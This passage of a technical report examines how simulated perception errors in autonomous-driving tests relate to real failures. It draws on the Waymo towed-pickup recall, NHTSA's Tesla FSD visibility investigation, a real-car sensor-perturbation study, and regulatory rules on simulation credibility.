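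A tester who drew a new speed error at each step would probably have missed the failure, because the errors would largely have cancelled out. Errors in position or speed cannot represent the changes in the object's class or the second in which the software suppressed braking. Many learned controllers receive a table with no column for class, so a tester cannot include the class changes without first working out their effect on speed.

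### Two collisions with the same pickup

On 11 December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix came up behind a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was driving straight ahead in a turning lane, and the pickup stuck out into the Waymo car's lane on the right. The car hit the pickup at a low relative speed. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt in either collision.

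Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the collisions to prediction errors. The software could incorrectly predict the motion of a towed vehicle that was at a persistent angle to the vehicle towing it and did not follow directly behind. Waymo began updating its cars nine days after the collisions, and the recall covered 444 vehicles.

The recall report does not describe any failure to detect the pickup, so the pickup's observed position may have been accurate. Even with an accurate position, a prediction can be wrong if the software assumes that a vehicle moves in the direction it points. For example, if a pickup moving at 10 m/s points 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, its predicted position after two seconds will be 6.8 metres too far to one side. The recall report does not give the actual prediction, which may have been wrong in some other way.

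A tester could produce the same prediction by adding a persistent error of 3.4 m/s to the pickup's sideways speed. This test would show that the car can hit a vehicle whose motion it misjudges, but it would lead engineers to look for a fault in the sensors, although Waymo had to change the software. A more direct test would simulate the towed pickup accurately and add no error. But testers would have to think of that situation first, since simulated vehicles normally travel in the direction they face.

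The two collisions were not independent, because both cars ran the same software and made the same mistake in the same rare situation. If a fleet shares such a fault, confidence limits calculated as if every drive were independent will be too narrow.

### Glare, fog and dust

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has been investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) since October 2024 because of crashes in poor visibility. FSD is a camera-only driver-assistance system that the driver has to supervise. By March 2026 the agency had identified nine incidents, one of them fatal. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), FSD did not recognise common conditions that impaired its cameras, or it warned the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more such crashes,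 and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla had started updating the software that recognises impaired cameras. Tesla's analysis was that the update might have affected three of the nine incidents. NHTSA also suspects that gaps in Tesla's data led to under-reporting, so there may have been more than nine.

On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, reports that this stage typically takes up to 18 months and is the last before the agency closes a case or seeks a recall. The case was still open in early December 2026.

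Adding a limited error to a car's position cannot reproduce a failure to detect the car. Suppose the ego vehicle approaches a stopped car at 30 m/s and brakes at 6 m/s², so it needs 75 metres to stop. If it starts braking when the car appears to be 75 metres away but is actually 5.5 metres closer, it will hit the car at about 8 m/s. If glare hides the car until it is 40 metres away, the ego vehicle will hit it at about 20 m/s, even if it brakes at once.

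A tester could simulate the late detection by deleting the stopped car from the list until the ego vehicle is 40 metres away. This would not reproduce the other half of the alleged defect, that FSD did not recognise how poorly it could see. A driver or a cautious controller could slow down in fog before any car appears. A controller that receives only a list of vehicles cannot distinguish an empty road from a road it cannot see, unless the list comes with some measure of visibility.

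In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, NHTSA asked for figures that testers rarely have. For clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, it requested the greatest distances at which FSD can detect and classify objects, and the accuracy of its relative speed measurements. Answers were due on 12 August. Testers could use those figures to base simulated errors on real measurements, but companies can ask NHTSA to keep such material confidential.

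Another question in the letter is what Tesla has done to reduce false detections and the unnecessary braking they cause in poor visibility, and what the trade-offs were. Software that ignores more of the doubtful detections will brake unnecessarily less often but may miss more real cars. Regulators have so far treated unnecessary braking as the less serious problem. According to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026), NHTSA closed that case because the demonstrated hazard was low.

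Another investigation may concern missed detections. In *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, Lambert (2026) reported in September that the agency is examining openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software, after five crashes into stopped vehicles. It is not yet established whether the software detected those vehicles.

### What simple state errors leave out

These cases involve several faults that a limited error in position or speed represents badly or not at all. The table adds others that appeared in earlier sections, with a way to include each in a test that alters the list of vehicles:

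| Left out | Why an added error is not enough | How a tester could include it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed objects | The vehicle is absent from the list | Delete a vehicle for a chosen period |
| Phantom objects | There is no true vehicle whose state could be wrong | Insert a false vehicle |
| Wrong classes | The class can change the predicted path while the position stays correct | Change the class during the drive and restart the track |
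| Delay | The error depends on how the other vehicle has moved since the measurement | Supply old observations |
| Faults shared by several sensors | Many observations fail at once, including those meant as a backup | Make several sensors or vehicles fail in the same period |
| Errors that depend on the ego vehicle's motion | Steering or braking changes the error | Calculate the error from the ego vehicle's movements |
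| Error in the ego vehicle's own position | Most tests supply its own state exactly | Misplace the ego vehicle, then recalculate what it observes |

Error models fitted to a real detector can include the first three only if their designers chose to model them. A guarantee for errors up to a fixed bound doesn't cover any of the three.

Faults with a shared cause can undo much of the benefit of having several sensors. Suppose heavy spray affects a car 1% of the time, and the camera and the lidar each miss the vehicle ahead in half of the frames with spray and in no others. Each sensor then misses the vehicle in 0.5% of all frames. If the misses were unrelated, both sensors would miss it in 0.0025% of frames. Because spray affects both, they miss it together in 0.25% of frames, 100 times as often, even if their misses during spray are independent of each other.

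An error that depends on the ego vehicle's own motion can create a feedback loop. A simple camera system can estimate the distance to the car ahead from the angle between the horizon and the point where that car touches the road. If the camera is 1.5 metres above the road and the car ahead is 40 metres away, the angle is 2.15 degrees. When the ego vehicle brakes, its nose dips. If it dips by half a degree and the software doesn't correct for this, the car ahead appears to be 52 metres away. A controller that braked because the gap was too short might then release the brakes, which would raise the nose and make the gap look short again. An error drawn in advance would not reproduce this loop because it would not change when the vehicle brakes.

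Turning has a similar effect. If the ego vehicle turns at 20 degrees per second and its software combines a lidar scan with a heading that is a tenth of a second old, the software misplaces every object by two degrees. A car 50 metres away would appear 1.7 metres to the side of its true position. The error disappears on straight roads, so a tester who measured it only on a motorway would find almost no error.

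The effect of an error in the ego vehicle's estimated position depends on where the other data come from. If the estimate is 1.5 metres too far to the left, the vehicle's sensors still measure the gaps to other cars correctly, but its map shows it close to the edge of the lane or beyond it. Cars that report their positions by radio all appear 1.5 metres too far to the right relative to the ego vehicle. A connected vehicle that uses both sensors and radio could list the same car twice.

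### Seventy-two perturbations and a real car

The most direct evidence on how artificial errors affect a real car comes from *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, published in July 2026. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco altered the sensor data of a Volkswagen Passat while the car drove itself along a public street. They used 41 changes to camera images and 31 to lidar scans, such as noise, blur, missing regions, and artificial rain, fog and snow.

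The car ran one of two driving systems. The camera system is a neural network that takes an image and returns a steering command. The researchers trained it on about 292,000 images from 150 drives on the same street. The lidar system is a small version of Autoware, which groups nearby lidar points into objects and plans a path around them. It uses conventional rules rather than neural networks for both detection and planning. The study therefore does not test a learned controller that reads a list of vehicles, because only the lidar system has such a list.

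The tests had three stages:

1. The researchers applied each change at several strengths to a recorded drive of 128 seconds. For the camera, they measured how much the steering command changed. For lidar, they measured how many of the original detections survived and how far the detected objects moved.
2. They replayed recordings on the car's own computers to check whether each change ran fast enough, within 33 milliseconds for an image and 200 for a lidar scan.
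3. They applied the remaining changes to live sensor data while the car drove at 20 km/h. They started with the strongest setting and tried weaker ones only if the car failed, for example by leaving the road or hitting a parked car.

The street was 450 metres long, with three curves, no lane markings and parked cars that partly blocked the lane. It had no intersections or pedestrian crossings.

The second stage excluded some of the most detailed weather models. Two simulations of snow took an average of 22 and 36 seconds per lidar scan, more than 100 times the limit. Lambertenghi and colleagues replaced such models with a simpler rule that keeps a lidar point at distance *d* with probability e^(−α*d*). If α is 0.02 per metre, 82% of points are kept at 10 metres and 37% at 50 metres. They also added false points near the car to imitate reflections from snow or droplets. A test on a real car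 may therefore use less realistic weather than a test in a simulator, where each step can take as long as necessary.

### Offline errors and failures on the road

Lambertenghi and colleagues compared the stages using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the cases in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. For the camera, the correlation between the error on recordings and the failure rate on the road was 0.56. For lidar, the correlation between lost detections and failures was 0.40, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.61. The distance that detected objects moved had no statistically significant relationship with failures. Larger offline errors therefore tended to go with more failures, but there were many exceptions.

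These are some of the camera results. The offline error is the average squared change in steering, so 2.66 corresponds to a typical change of about 93 degrees at the steering wheel and 0.10 to about 18 degrees:

| Change to the image | Average offline error | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Snowflakes | 2.66 | Failed at the four strongest of five settings |
| Sun glare | 1.27 | Failed at the three strongest settings |
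| Raindrops | 0.80 | Completed the route at the strongest setting |
| Evened-out brightness | 0.65 | Completed the route at the strongest setting, with very unsteady steering |
| Blur like that of frosted glass | 0.23 | Failed at the three strongest settings |
| Filter that keeps only fine detail | 0.10 | Collision at the strongest setting, after 96% of the route |

The blur had less than a third of the raindrops' offline error but caused three failures. A likely reason is that its steering errors were mostly in the same direction, while larger errors in alternating directions partly cancel. An average squared error cannot distinguish these two patterns. In the runs the car completed, the blur led to the largest average deviation from the normal path of any camera change, although the steering was fairly smooth.

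Lambertenghi and colleagues also report that none of the five worst camera cases offline were among the five worst on the road. This matters less than it seems to. The number of runs implies that the car drove each setting about once, so each setting either passed or failed, and more than 30 camera settings tied for the worst result, which makes the choice of the worst five arbitrary. Among the camera changes that ran fast enough, the five with the highest average offline error all caused failures on the road, each at three or more settings.

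The reported interval for the correlation of 0.56, which runs from 0.46 to 0.64, may also be too narrow. About 70 camera runs would normally give an interval of roughly 0.38 to 0.70. The researchers may have counted the weaker settings they never drove as passes. That is a sensible assumption, but it would make the result look more precise than the actual runs justify.

### Small lidar errors that ended in collisions

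The lidar results are closer to the subject of state errors, because this system turns each scan into a list of objects. In two of the tests, Lambertenghi and colleagues added noise only to the lidar points from other vehicles:

| Change to the scan | Detections that survived offline, average | Largest position error offline | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise on other vehicles' points | 93.6% | 0.13 m | Collision at all three settings |
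| Uniform noise on other vehicles' points | 97.0% | 0.06 m | Collision at all three settings |
| Random loss of points everywhere | 73.9% | 0.44 m | Completed the route at the strongest setting |
| Narrower field of view | 38.0% | 0.14 m | Collision at two of three settings |

The position errors are averages over all detected objects, at the setting where they were largest. The car failed every time when there was noise on other vehicles, although that noise looked almost harmless in the offline figures. An error model fitted to those figures would delete at most about 6% of detections and move the rest by around ten centimetres, far less than the errors in most of the simulated tests described earlier. The random loss of points removed about a quarter of the detections but caused no failure.

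Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that timing explains this. They noticed that vehicles briefly disappeared from the list and reappeared in the next frames, so the planner kept receiving different obstacles and may not have settled on a path. The average share of surviving detections does not show this flickering. Their measure of detections within five metres of the car would not show it well either, and they calculated it only for runs without a failure, which excludes the two kinds of noise that always ended in a collision.

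Another possible cause is delay. Adding noise to particular vehicles took about 0.11 seconds per scan, because the software first had to find those vehicles in the original data. At 20 km/h, the car travels 0.6 metres in that time. But removing regions from the scan took just as long and caused no failure at the strongest setting, so delay alone probably does not explain the failures.

More than two-thirds of the lidar runs ended in failure, partly because the researchers tried weaker settings only after a stronger one had failed. Many of the failures were collisions at one place early in the route. An awkwardly parked car there could have made the system fail after almost any disturbance. Several undisturbed drives on the same day would show how often the car had trouble there anyway. The six collisions in runs with noise on other vehicles are good evidence of a problem, but the comparison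 with other changes depends on single runs on one street.

The car measured its own position to within about two centimetres, so even this real-car study leaves out errors in the ego vehicle's position. The study also had none of the moving traffic that most simulated tests focus on, and the car drove slowly enough that many errors would be much less serious than at 70 km/h.

The study compares tests on recordings, not in a simulator, with driving on the road. Tests on recordings are open-loop, so small errors cannot accumulate. A closed-loop simulator might have predicted the failures better, or it might have predicted them worse because its images and lidar scans would also be artificial. The correlations of 0.56 and 0.40 are therefore evidence against judging a driving system by how much its output changes on recorded data, but they do not measure how well simulation works.

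### Comparing simulators with each other and with real cars

If two simulators give different results for the same test, at least one of them doesn't match the real road. The lane-keeping system mentioned earlier, for example, failed on a road in two simulators and passed in a third. Borg and colleagues (2021), in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, ran the same tests of a pedestrian-detection system in two commercial simulators and found notable differences in which tests broke the safety requirements and in how the cars and pedestrians moved. They recommend using more than one simulator. Matching results are weaker evidence than they seem, though, because simulators can share the same simplification. If both leave out spray, for instance, neither will show any failures it causes.

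Direct comparisons with real vehicles often use small model cars, which are cheap and safe to crash. In *Mind the Gap!* (2022), Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella tested a driving network on a small physical car and on a detailed digital copy of it. Some results carried over, but there were important differences even with a faithful copy. Smith and colleagues got a more encouraging result with one-tenth-scale cars, where removing the safety filter led to collisions both in simulation and on the track.

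A model car has some of the same problems as a full-size car, such as imperfect motors and delayed messages. However, it does not drive in fog at 100 km/h, and its sensors are usually different. Success on a small track is therefore better evidence about the controller and its timing than about perception.

A tester can also compare one part of a simulator with reality. Zhu and Feng did this and found that a lidar detector missed far fewer distant vehicles in CARLA than in real recordings. Testers who alter the list of vehicles can similarly compare the size, duration and direction of the errors they add with those of the real perception system's errors.

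### Rules on the credibility of simulation

Regulators already require some of these comparisons when a manufacturer uses simulation to get a vehicle approved. The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles, accepts virtual tests but requires the manufacturer to demonstrate that they are credible. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which prepares vehicle rules that many countries apply, uses the same approach in its guidelines for validating automated driving systems. Both base credibility on five properties:

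- what the simulation can do, and the risks of relying on it
- how accurately it reproduces measured data
- whether its data and algorithms are sound
- what training and experience its users need
- how well it suits the intended test.

The manufacturer has to compare the simulation with physical tests. It can validate the complete simulation as well as individual parts, such as the models of the sensors, the vehicle and the surroundings. It also has to consider how uncertainty in the inputs affects the results.

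These rules apply to approval, not research, so the published tests of state errors did not have to meet them, but the rules are still a useful standard. An error drawn uniformly between −3 and 3 metres would be hard to defend as a sensor model without measurements from the sensor. It could be easier to defend as a stress test, where the tester claims that the controller copes with errors of that size but makes no claim about how often they occur.

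Comparing a simulation with physical tests checks it only under the conditions tested. A simulation that matches a real car on a dry test track may still misrepresent low sun or a vehicle towed at an angle. Approval authorities therefore also rely on track tests, road tests, audits and reports of incidents after approval.

### Why testers still need simulation

Alternatives to simulation also have serious limits. The most dangerous state errors are those that cause a crash at speed, and nobody can responsibly test them with real pedestrians or oncoming traffic. The study by Lambertenghi and colleagues needed a slow car and a quiet street, although the failures it examined would be far more dangerous at higher speeds or in busier traffic.

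Road tests are also hard to repeat because the light changes, people move their parked cars, and puddles dry. Lambertenghi and colleagues drove all the third-stage camera tests in quick succession on one day to limit these differences. The paired runs described in the last section, with and without an error, are much easier to arrange in a simulator.

Simulation's greatest advantage is perhaps scale. Lambertenghi and colleagues completed 119 drives with altered sensor data, while the four-way intersection simulation in the last section included hundreds of millions of runs. A road test could not measure a crash rate of one or two per million, even if it reproduced every sensor fault perfectly.

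Artificial errors can also be useful without being realistic. In the last part of their study, Lambertenghi and colleagues retrained the camera network on its original images together with altered copies, each with one randomly chosen change. They then drove the original and the retrained network along the full route, three times in each of several real conditions:

| Condition | Original network, routes completed | Retrained network, routes completed |
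|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Low sun | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In the four difficult conditions, the original network completed one of 12 drives and the retrained network completed all 12. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The retrained network also stayed closer to the normal path, including in good weather, so the added robustness did not worsen ordinary driving.

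The altered images were crude imitations of mud, glare and rain. They seem to have helped by making the network learn to steer without relying on easily disturbed details. Realistic faults may therefore matter less in training than in testing, which is meant to predict what will happen on the road.

None of the 12 drives failed, but the true failure rate in these conditions could still be as high as 22%. The researchers trained and tested on the same street, though in different seasons, and some of the artificial changes resembled the real conditions in the test. The altered copies also doubled the training set, and the study did not test a network given the same amount of extra training on unaltered images.

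The experiment altered camera images, so it only indirectly supports training with errors in observed positions and speeds. Shi and colleagues found in simulation that training a motorway-merge policy with faults could make it more robust to them, but their training and test faults came from similar sources. A more direct test would be to add simple artificial errors to the list of vehicle states a controller reads during training, then drive the controller with a real detector in fog or low sun.
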